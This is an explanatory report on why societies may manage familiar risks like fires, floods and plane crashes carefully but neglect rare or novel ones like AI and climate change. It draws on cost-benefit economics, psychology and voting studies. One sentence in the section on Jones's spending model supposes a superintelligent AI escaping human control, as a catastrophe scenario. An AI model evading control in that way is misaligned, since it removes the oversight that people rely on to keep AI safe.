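# Why Societies That Handle Everyday Risks Well May Neglect Dangers from AI and the Environment

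## What everyday care looks like and where it comes from

Modern societies manage many familiar dangers with some care. Households insure against fire, inspectors visit restaurant kitchens, and regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers. Many writers on climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the same societies take far less care over dangers that are rare, new or slow, including some that could do much more harm than a house fire or a plane crash. This report calls that alleged difference the gap. The most extreme of these dangers are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have proposed explanations for the gap, though not everyone accepts that it exists.

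### Putting a price on a danger

To take rational care over a danger is to estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, to compare that with the cost of prevention, and to revise the estimate when experience shows it to be wrong. The probability of a harm multiplied by its size is the expected loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a $300,000 house is an expected loss of $300, and a precaution that removed the chance entirely would be worth $300 to an owner who cared only about averages. (Most owners care about more than averages, which is why they pay insurers a premium above the expected loss.)

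Because deaths are harder to price than houses, regulators use the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people on average will pay $10 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, the value is $10 times 100,000, or $1 million. It is "emphatically not the value of a human life", as Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) write in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. Actual American figures are higher than in this example. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department adjusts for prices and incomes, puts the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

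Smoke alarms are a convenient example because fire departments count fires. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019), a National Fire Protection Association report, gives an average of 355,400 reported home fires a year in 2012–2016. Ahrens's estimate of how many homes lack an alarm implies roughly 125 million households, or about one reported fire a year for every 350 homes. There were 12.3 deaths per 1,000 fires in homes without a working alarm and 5.7 in homes with one. Suppose an alarm costs $30 and lasts ten years.

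| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance of a reported fire in one home over ten years | 2.8% |
| Fewer deaths per 1,000 fires with a working alarm | 6.6 |
| Expected deaths prevented per home over ten years | about 1 in 5,300 |
| Value at $14.2 million per statistical life | about $2,700 |
| Assumed price of the alarm | $30 |

This calculation overstates the alarm's benefit. Homes with working alarms probably differ in other ways from homes without them, so the alarm may not cause the whole difference in deaths. Alarms also fail. In one five-state follow-up that Ahrens describes, only a third of the alarms from an installation programme were still in place and working eight to ten years later. But if the alarm causes only half the difference and works for only three of the ten years, the benefit is still about $400.

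Programmes that hand out alarms seem to have a smaller margin of benefit over cost, since they must pay for delivery and many of the homes they reach already have a working alarm. *Smoke Alarm Giveaway and Installation Programs*, a modelling study of a small, high-risk community, found benefits of 2.1 times the cost for giving alarms away and 2.3 times for installing them. In *Economic evaluation of smoke alarm distribution methods in Baltimore, Maryland*, Diamond-Smith, Bishai and colleagues estimated that a door-to-door programme by the city's fire department cost $28,252 per death averted. The figure is this low because firefighters made the visits while on call, so their time cost nothing extra. When health workers went door to door beforehand to announce the visits, each additional death averted cost $284,501, which is ten times as much but still a small fraction of the value of a statistical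 life.

Economists have estimated what many precautions cost for each year of life they save. Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, collected published American analyses and restated their results as net cost per year of life saved, so that readers could compare the precautions.

An agency can also stop putting a monetary value on the harm it prevents. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its standard for fine particles in the air and estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. In January 2026 the agency announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said that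 the EPA would still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that the same analysis gave six lines to the uncertainty of the costs. They seem right on the narrow point that a benefit with no dollar value can't be weighed directly against a cost that has one. Few less familiar dangers have anything like the data that exist on fine particles, so if uncertainty is a reason to leave a harm out of the calculation, most new dangers will be left out.

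### How people learn from errors

The smoke-alarm calculation works because its inputs are good, and they are good because fires keep happening. People also learn from everyday mistakes without any statistics. A shopper who buys an unripe melon finds out at dinner and presses the fruit harder next week. Mistakes like hers are frequent and easy to see, and the person who makes them loses her own money. Much of what people credit to good judgement comes from this kind of feedback, meaning news of how a decision turned out that reaches someone who can decide differently next time.

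Plane crashes are too rare and too deadly for pilots to learn about them this way, so aviation relies on institutions instead. Investigators recover the wreckage and the flight recorders, work out what failed and publish their findings. Regulators can then order a repair or a change in training at every airline that flies the same aircraft, including airlines that have never had a crash.

Fire safety has a more mixed record. In 1977 only 22 percent of American households had a smoke alarm, compared with 96 or 97 percent in surveys since 2000. Reported home fires fell from 724,000 in 1977 to 357,000 in 2017, though these counts don't show how much of the fall is due to alarms. According to the National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries*, fire deaths have fallen by 40 percent since 1980, but the 3,920 civilian deaths in 2024 were 37 percent above the record low of 2012.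 The risk to any one person remains small, at 13.1 deaths per million people in 2023, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics*.

Households also handle everyday risks less well than the spread of smoke alarms suggests. Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024) summarises a federal survey that found an alarm in 99 percent of homes, but 61 percent of households tested theirs less than once a month and 33 percent never did. In 16 percent of households, residents believed all their alarms worked when at least one was faulty.

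People neglect smoke alarms partly because nearly all the feedback they get from them is unwanted alarms. When an alarm fails in a fire that should have set it off, the most common cause is a missing or disconnected battery (43 percent of cases), and Ahrens notes that people often cut the power because of unwanted alarms. In a 2010 poll, 73 percent of those whose alarm had gone off in the past year said cooking had triggered it, and none said a fire had. People will neglect even a familiar danger that is close to home and cheap to guard against if their everyday experience of the precaution is mostly annoyance.

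Rare, new and slow dangers break the link in other ways. People may not live long enough to learn from a rare danger. A new one has no record to consult, and a slow one may harm people who had no part in the decision. Nobody would be able to act on the lessons of an existential catastrophe, so people would have to learn from smaller accidents, theory or experiments.

### Pinker's two mindsets

The psychologist Steven Pinker states the gap most sharply, although he was writing about strange beliefs, not safety. He starts from the view that people reason well where they have to. *An excerpt from Steven Pinker's latest book Rationality* (Pinker, 2021) cites Louis Liebenberg, who spent decades with the San, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, and described how they use scraps of evidence to infer things they cannot see. In the book's preface, published in Harvard Magazine's *Thinking Straight*,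 Pinker adds that people do better on problems close to their lived reality.

In a later essay for the magazine *Persuasion*, Pinker divides belief into two zones. The reality zone covers physical objects, the people we meet and our memories of dealing with them. People test these beliefs, for example by touching paint to see whether it is wet, because reality "punishes people for delusions". The mythology zone covers the distant past, the unknowable future, faraway places, remote centers of power and the very small or very large. For most of history, nobody could find out the truth about these things, and being wrong about them made no difference to most people. So people chose beliefs that entertained them, lifted their spirits or marked them as good members of their group.

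Pinker's best illustration is Pizzagate, the false story that Hillary Clinton ran a child sex ring out of a Washington pizzeria. He cites the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's observation that almost none of the believers called the police or did anything else that such a crime would call for. One left a one-star review. An exception was a man who burst in with guns. On this reading, most believers were expressing their dislike of Clinton rather than reporting a fact.

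If people place global warming or the behaviour of future machines in the mythology zone, they could sincerely call either one a grave danger and change nothing in their lives. This is a plausible account of the gap. But evidence does not constrain mythological beliefs, so they can either exaggerate or understate a danger, and a story about the end of the world may be as gripping as one in which everything turns out well. Pinker's contrast therefore gives a reason to expect people to judge remote dangers poorly, but not necessarily to neglect them.

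The line between near and far is also less clear than the two zones imply. Smoke alarms hang in people's hallways and vaccines go into their arms, yet Pinker explains resistance to vaccines by old intuitions about contamination and by distrust of experts. Much everyday realism also rests on trust in others. Pinker reports that he has had five Covid vaccinations while understanding almost nothing of how they work, because he trusts institutions whose procedures weed out error. On that evidence, access to feedback, and to someone trustworthy who collects it, predicts good judgement better than distance does.

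### What the gap might be

People who speak of a gap may mean that the public does not see a danger, that the public sees it but does nothing, or that the public acts but its institutions do not. Smoke alarms provide a small example of each. The households that wrongly believed all their alarms worked did not see the problem. Someone who knows that alarms need testing but never tests them sees it and does nothing. In the third case, residents have alarms, but the better ones required by safety codes do not get installed. Codes have for many years required alarms in new homes to run on mains power with a battery as backup. There were 3.6 deaths per 1,000 fires in homes with hardwired alarms, compared with 8.4 in homes with battery-powered alarms. Yet in a 2011 survey, 30 percent of homes that were less than five years old and had alarms had only battery-powered ones.

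Each version needs different evidence and a different remedy. A poll that finds widespread worry about a danger counts against the claim that people do not see it, but not against the other two claims. A leaflet may help a household that does not know its alarm battery is dead, but it will do little for one that knows and has put off buying a new one.

Explanations for why societies neglect new dangers fall into four groups. Some researchers blame habits of thought, such as judging a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, which makes an unprecedented danger seem unlikely. Others blame motivated belief, in which people hold views that comfort them or please their group, especially when being wrong does them almost no harm (the economist Bryan Caplan calls this rational irrationality). A third group looks to incentives, above all the collective action problem, in which each party gains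 by not acting although all would be better off if all acted. The fourth concerns institutions, which people often design in response to a past disaster, so there may be no institution responsible for a new danger.

These families overlap. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Enough with the quackery, Pinker says*, Pinker describes the standard collective action problem, in which each shepherd gains by grazing his sheep on the town commons, but together they strip it bare. He then applies it to belief. Each person gains standing in a political sect by praising its sacred ideas, and society ends up with worse policies. This example involves both an incentive and a motivated belief, an overlap that will make it hard to attribute any single case to one family alone.

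The claim that societies handle everyday risks well but neglect dangers from AI and the environment still needs testing. Low spending on a danger may be correct, so showing neglect takes more than a large possible harm. It also takes some evidence of how probable the harm is and an effective precaution that would cost less than the expected loss. Pinker himself is among those who doubt that the danger from AI is real.

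A society may also err by fearing too much. Pinker suggests that for people guarding against enemy plots, a false alarm may do less harm than a missed attack, and the same reasoning can justify heavy precautions against an unlikely catastrophe. But false alarms still do harm, as the disconnected batteries show, and so does spending money on the wrong danger. At the cost per death averted in Baltimore's standard programme, a misdirected million dollars could have prevented about 35 deaths.

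## What ordinary safety accounting says about AI

Economists can value protection against an AI catastrophe with the same method they use to value a smoke alarm. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, does this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). In the catastrophes he considers, someone uses AI to invent a virus deadlier than smallpox, or a system far more intelligent than people escapes human control. Jones does not claim to know how likely either is, and uses a 1 percent chance that everyone dies as a working figure.

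### From one life to a national budget

Jones values a life at $10 million, which is less than the US Department of Transportation now uses. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth 1 percent of that, or $100,000, to each person who faces it. American GDP per person is about $85,000, so removing the risk for everyone would be worth more than a year's GDP. The value can exceed a year's income because removing the risk protects all the years a person has left, perhaps forty. Spread over two decades, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of GDP per person. Jones rounds this to 5 percent.

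Jones's calculation counts only people alive today. Many writers on existential risk appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but readers who reject that appeal can still accept the calculation.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. In the pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP, as people cut back on work and shopping, in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If AI is at least as dangerous, he argues, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. The comparison is loose, and Jones says there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. The pandemic also shows what a rich country will give up once people are dying and anyone can see how staying at home might prevent an infection, whereas Jones is asking for the money before deaths begin.

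### How well the money has to work

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. Research on AI safety has no record like the fire statistics used in the smoke-alarm calculation, so Jones has to assume how well it works. In his baseline case, half of the 1 percent risk would remain regardless of spending, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

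On these assumptions, the best level of spending in his model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Since the inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He drew the risk from between 0 and 2 percent, the removable share from between 0 and 100 percent, and the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 percent, mostly where the risk was very small or the spending did little good.

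These recommendations appear too high on the paper's own figures. Jones values the removable half of the risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of a year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that half. The cause seems to be that the model counts ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost. A hand calculation gives a similar result. Spending a year's GDP would cost each person about $85,000, while cutting the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the right amount to spend would be nothing. His simulations share the problem, so they only weakly support the claim that spending 1 percent of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

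The case for spending more still holds in a simpler form, based on how much a given budget would have to reduce the chance of extinction to pay for itself. Valuing the lives of about 340 million Americans at $10 million each gives a total of $3,400 trillion. Dividing the budget by that total gives the break-even reduction.

| Total spending | Cut in the chance of extinction needed to break even | As a share of a 1% risk |
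|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 3.4 million | 0.003% |
| $100 billion | 1 in 34,000 | 0.3% |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | 1 in 11,000 | 0.9% |
| $31 trillion (a year of GDP) | 1 in 110 | 91% |

The last trillion dollars of spending would have to achieve a great deal to be justified, whereas the first billion needs to achieve very little. Jones's more modest proposal is more consistent with this than his model is. In the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion, "easy to justify."

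### What anyone spends now

Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right level of spending is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Totals for actual spending are rough. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an unofficial online estimate that should be treated with some caution, puts worldwide spending in 2025 at between $700 million and $1.25 billion. More than half of that is AI developers' own work, which includes training models on human ratings of their answers. This training makes models safer in some respects, but it also improves the product, and a stricter definition of safety work would exclude much of it.

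Charitable funding is also hard to count. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes its figures as "often best guesses" and warns that some grants may appear twice. Funding seems to be growing quickly, though. The *Bulletin*'s notes report that one funder, Longview, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total.

Even the high estimate of $1.25 billion is about one eightieth of Jones's $100 billion and 0.004 percent of American GDP. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A field with a few thousand researchers could not usefully spend that much on safety next year, but it does not need to, according to the break-even table. At present spending levels, another billion dollars would pay for itself by reducing a 1 percent risk by one part in 34,000, which sensible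 work could very likely achieve if the risk is real.

### Setting the danger against the benefits

The calculation so far assumes that advanced AI will arrive. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked whether to use it at all. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year, about five times the historical American rate, and that each year of using it would carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see what the answer depends on.

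The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When gamma is 2 or more, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

In Jones's model, people should keep using AI until the value of a year of life reaches the gain in growth divided by the annual risk. Here that is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or ten years' consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. For that value to rise from six to ten, consumption has to grow 55-fold if gamma is 1, but only by 57 percent if gamma is 2.

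| Gamma | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 percent, the ratio falls to five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so it is best not to use AI at all, whatever the value of gamma.

Another version of the model allows AI to cut death rates too. If AI halved them, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable one-time risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent when gamma is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent when gamma is 3. Unlike extra consumption, extra years of life keep adding value without approaching a limit. A person who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI in exchange for a cure. The model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death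 of a tenth of the population, though Jones notes that many people would disagree.

Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one expects cures and the other expects more consumer goods. Their disagreement would not show that either was neglecting the danger. Both would still have reason to take precautions that sacrifice little, since even someone who would accept a 25 percent risk for the sake of a cure would prefer a 20 percent risk.

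### The comparison with nuclear power

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, judges AI by the risks society already tolerates from other technologies. In an interview with Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he takes one in ten million per year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Because extinction would be far worse, he sets its acceptable chance between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

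The comparison mixes annual risks with total ones. Russell's meltdown figure is for a single year. Whitworth reports it alongside estimates of AI risk that range from 10 percent (Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive) to 25 percent (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive). Those estimates have no time limit, and Amodei's covers catastrophic harm in general. Dividing them by Russell's limits gives a multiple between 10 million and 250 million, far above the one he states. A fairer comparison would convert the AI estimates to annual risks. For example, a 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 percent a year.

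The figure of one in ten million is also much stricter than the usual regulatory benchmark. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long aimed for no more than one accident with serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, with stricter goals for accidents that release a lot of radioactivity. Reports of Russell's figure vary, and Koch gives his example as one in a million. The table below keeps Russell's rule that extinction should be 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown.

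| Acceptable chance of a meltdown per year | Acceptable chance of extinction per year | How far a 1% annual risk exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Whitworth) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 1 million to 10 million times |
| 1 in a million (Koch) | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| 1 in 10,000 (US regulator's goal) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

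Russell's conclusion holds up better than his arithmetic, because even with the loosest benchmark, a 1 percent annual risk is at least a thousand times too high. His rule is also lenient, since extinction would kill far more than 100 times as many people as a meltdown.

A more serious difficulty is that no one can yet calculate such a figure for an advanced AI system, as nuclear engineers can for a reactor. Those engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, and they can work out which combinations of failures would melt the core. Russell wants AI developers to prove that the risk is below a set limit before they release a product. If they took that literally, they could not release their most capable systems. He does not expect them to hold back voluntarily because, as he told Fortune (2026), their heads cannot disarm "unilaterally".

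### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. No past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to serve as a guide, in the way that past fires help an insurer estimate the chance of a house fire. There is also no theory that predicts what advanced AI will do, as the laws of motion predict the path of an asteroid. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as guesswork expressed as a number. A good forecasting record does not help much, because people earn such records on fairly common events, where a habit of exaggerating tiny risks would barely affect their scores.

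Estimates of existential risk from AI look unstable. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting ordinary questions, was 0.38 percent. Differences of this size matter a great deal in Jones's model, where lowering the assumed risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent cuts recommended spending from 15.8 percent of GDP to nothing.

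But a government has to act on some estimate of the risk. If it spends almost nothing, it is acting as though the risk were tiny or impossible to reduce, and it has no better evidence for that than Jones has for 1 percent. The EPA's decision to stop pricing the benefits of cleaner air raised the same problem. A government can also start from the cost of a precaution, as in the break-even table, and ask whether the precaution would pay for itself even on a sceptic's estimate.

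Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody can show that a billion dollars lowers the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million either, and that anyone who imagines a catastrophe could make the same demand. This is a fair objection to spending justified only by the arithmetic. It is weaker against measures with other justifications, such as testing whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that would do good even if the existential risk were negligible. The dispute is mainly over very expensive measures, such as halting development, whose benefit depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can reliably estimate.

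### Whether people can do the sum

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people can use the probabilities of disasters when they know them. They asked Americans to imagine running an organisation that works to prevent human extinction, with $100 million to divide among three possible disasters. Participants saw the chance of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that chance. Their goal was to maximise the chance that none of the three happened.

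Humanity survives only if it escapes every disaster, so the chances of surviving each one multiply. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving and another that it has a 40 percent chance of surviving. One project would raise the 4 percent to 9 percent, and another would raise the 40 percent to 80 percent.

| Choice | Chance of surviving both |
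|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4% × 40% = 1.6% |
| Raise 4% to 9% | 9% × 40% = 3.6% |
| Raise 40% to 80% | 4% × 80% = 3.2% |

The project that adds 5 percentage points is better than the one that adds 40, because it more than doubles the overall chance of survival while the other exactly doubles it. In general, money should go first to the disaster where the budget can increase the chance of surviving it by the largest proportion.

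In the first experiment, 783 participants passed an attention check and each made six such decisions. They gave more money to disasters where money could do more, as they should have, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. Two further versions brought the total to 2,072 people. One gave the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. The other also told participants by how much spending the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival. Neither improved the decisions, and 59 percent of people failed the attention check in the version with multipliers, compared with about 35 percent in the first experiment.

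The mistake may be less serious than it sounds. Suppose each project in the example would use the whole $100 million, and half the money buys half the improvement. The best split, $60 million for the less survivable catastrophe and $40 million for the other, gives a 3.92 percent chance of surviving both. An even split gives 3.90 percent. Multiplying the chances also matters much less when survival is likely. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 99 and 95 percent, raising either one by half a percentage point adds almost the same amount to the chance of surviving both, and the ordinary rule of buying the biggest risk reduction per dollar works well. Jones's 1 percent risk falls in that range.

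The experiment also lacked a comparison with everyday hazards whose chances multiply in the same way, such as a machine that stops if any one of three parts fails. Elga and colleagues suspect that people find multiplied chances hard whatever the subject. Their results suggest that intuition is a poor guide to dividing such a budget, but do not show that people neglect extinction in particular. Elga and colleagues propose showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, so that nobody has to multiply the chances in their head.

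### Very large numbers

Even someone who could multiply perfectly would misjudge a risk if the size of the harm made no impression on them. Scope neglect is the failure to care more, or sufficiently more, when more people or animals are at risk. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. One explanation is that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and pay according to how that image makes them feel, and the feeling is much the same however many birds are at risk.

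Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, collects findings of this kind in his 2008 chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. In one study of drinking water, the risk of death rose about 600-fold, but the amount people would pay to avoid it rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

People show scope neglect even for a hazard as familiar as tap water, so scope neglect alone does not explain why societies would treat AI differently from fire. The difference may be that agencies correct for it when they assess familiar dangers. They use the value of a statistical life, which counts the thousandth death as much as the first. Where no agency does this, people's feelings about the danger go uncorrected.

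Yudkowsky also suggests that extinction triggers a different mode of thinking. People who would never hurt a child may respond to talk of human extinction by saying that perhaps the species does not deserve to survive. This is close to Pinker's idea of a mythology zone, where beliefs need not lead to action. Yudkowsky offers his suggestion as an observation, not an experimental finding, but Stefan Schubert and colleagues later tested a related question in a 2019 study. They asked people to compare a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most saw a bigger difference between peace and the first catastrophe than between the two catastrophes. More people judged extinction uniquely bad when asked to think about the long future it would cut off.

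## Why people prepare for floods only after one has struck

Floods are a good test of the idea that people guard against what they remember. They happen often enough to leave records, but a given town may go decades without a bad one. American homeowners can learn their risk from detailed public maps without having to live through a flood.

### Prisoners of experience

In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates published a study of how people living or running businesses on flood plains thought about the danger. He focused on LaFollette, a Tennessee town that had flooded in 1950, and compared it with five other places. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, quote his conclusion that such people are "very much prisoners of their experience". People seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from floods they had recently lived through. In Aurora, Indiana, where most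 people were sure that more floods would come, owners had installed pumps and moved their goods to higher floors. In two towns where people thought floods unlikely, they had done almost nothing.

Yudkowsky links Kates's finding to another, that people refuse flood insurance even when government subsidies bring its price below the expected loss. If that is right, they are not refusing because of the price. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties in the United States have no flood insurance.

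### What a flood does to insurance sales

Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases across the United States before and after large floods to test the role of experience. Ordinary home insurance excludes flood damage, so homeowners who want cover buy a separate policy and decide each year whether to renew it. The federal government sets the price, which hardly changes after a flood. If sales jump, the most likely reason is that people now think another flood is more probable.

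Gallagher obtained records of every such policy and analysed 2,704 counties from 1990 to 2007. The president declared a flood disaster at least once in 92 percent of them. Gallagher compared sales in each flooded community with its sales in the year before the flood, allowing for trends in its state. He assumed that the year a flood strikes a particular place is a matter of chance.

Flood insurance sales were flat in the years before a flood. In the year after, the number of policies per person was 9 percent higher than before. The increase then shrank, and after nine years it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same pattern followed when another flood hit the same community.

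The response is modest. If a quarter of a town's households had insurance, a 9 percent rise would bring the share to about 27 percent. Price may partly explain why more people don't buy it, because subsidies were less common than Yudkowsky suggests. Most homeowners paid 30 to 40 percent more than their expected flood damage, to cover the programme's running costs, and owners of many older buildings paid roughly the expected damage. But people also pay more than their expected loss for fire insurance, and some may skip flood insurance because they count on government relief.

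The jump is large and brief, which suggests that people ignore much of what they could know. Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years, a rate of 10 percent a year. Another flood the next year raises the estimate only to 11.8 percent (6 in 51). Someone who knows about only the last ten years, with one flood in them, would raise their estimate from 10 percent to 18 percent (2 in 11). Gallagher simulated both kinds of learner. People who gave equal weight to every flood on record would have reacted less than real homeowners did, and the effect would have lasted longer. The models that fitted best gave old floods less weight than recent ones. If the weight falls by 10 percent a year, a flood ten years ago counts about a third as much as one today.

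Sales could rise and fall in this way even if individuals do not forget, because people move house and newcomers may never have heard of the last flood. A model in which residents remember every flood since they arrived, but know of none before, can also match this pattern. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The increase in sales faded faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, but counties with high migration did not react more strongly to floods than other counties.

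### Learning from television

After a flood, insurance sales rose even in communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one. The increase was about 3 percent, a third of that in flooded communities, and sales stayed higher for six years. In markets with a declared flood, stations ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Viewers far from the water reacted as much as viewers close to it. Viewers also reacted no more strongly when the flooded area had a flood history like their own, although such a flood should have been better evidence of their own risk.

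Preparing for floods only after one has struck looks like a case of what psychologists call availability, the habit of judging a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. Pictures of a flooded street provide an example even if the street is nothing like the viewer's own. Gallagher considers availability one of several explanations that fit his data. Another is that looking up old floods takes effort, so people rely on what they already know.

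Availability often works well because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when less common events are easier to recall. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, students and members of the League of Women Voters learned how many Americans died in car accidents each year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They judged that accidents killed as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism. Coverage in two newspapers was similarly skewed, with more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. The coverage may have shaped people's beliefs, but editors may also have printed what readers already cared about.

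### How a levee can raise losses

Dams and levees can protect people from small floods but leave them more exposed to large ones. When Kates began his study, a quarter-century of federal flood works had not lowered average flood damage. One likely reason was that people had kept building on flood plains.

| Situation | Small flood, one year in 5 | Large flood, one year in 100 | Average loss per year |
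|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | $2 million | $20 million | $600,000 |
| Levee, same buildings | No damage | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Levee, four times as much property | No damage | $80 million | $800,000 |

The levee cuts losses by two-thirds until people build behind it. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 book by Ian Burton and colleagues, which reported that average yearly damage rises after such works because each remaining flood is so much more destructive. The town is still better off if the new houses and shops are worth more to it than the extra $200,000 a year in damage. But people may build without realising that a large flood can still come over the top. By preventing small floods, the levee also removes reminders that, Gallagher found, lead people to buy insurance.

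Yudkowsky concludes from this that a society well protected against minor hazards "will take no action against major risks". This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence from flood plains. Engineers must decide how large a flood a levee should withstand, and they can use records and models of floods that no resident remembers.

### Why leaders leave prevention to their successors

Governments could make up for short memories by paying for prevention in years without disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined whether American voters reward them for it. The study matched county results in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood control. It tested whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose, allowing for lasting differences between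 counties and for national swings.

Spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

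The estimated return on preparedness was high. Healy and Malhotra found that spending 1 percent more on it over two election cycles, or $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. When they included later years and allowed for interest and wear on the projects, the total rose to about $15. Statistical uncertainty in their main estimate implies a range of very roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project might return less if governments had already chosen the most urgent ones.

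Suppose a president has $27 million to spend before an election. On these figures, spending it on relief would win about 1,000 votes. Spending it on preparedness would prevent about $400 million of damage but win no detectable votes, and much of the benefit would come after the president had left office. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) describes the same incentive for disasters half a century away. Voters will not reward a leader for preventing such a disaster, so the leader leaves the problem to a successor, who has the same reason to wait.

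Healy and Malhotra found little sign that short-sightedness explains the votes, despite the word "myopic" in their title. Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. Direct relief payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, won votes, but relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters may simply notice money that reaches them personally. Successful prevention is also hard to see, because nobody can observe the damage it averted (the preparedness paradox).

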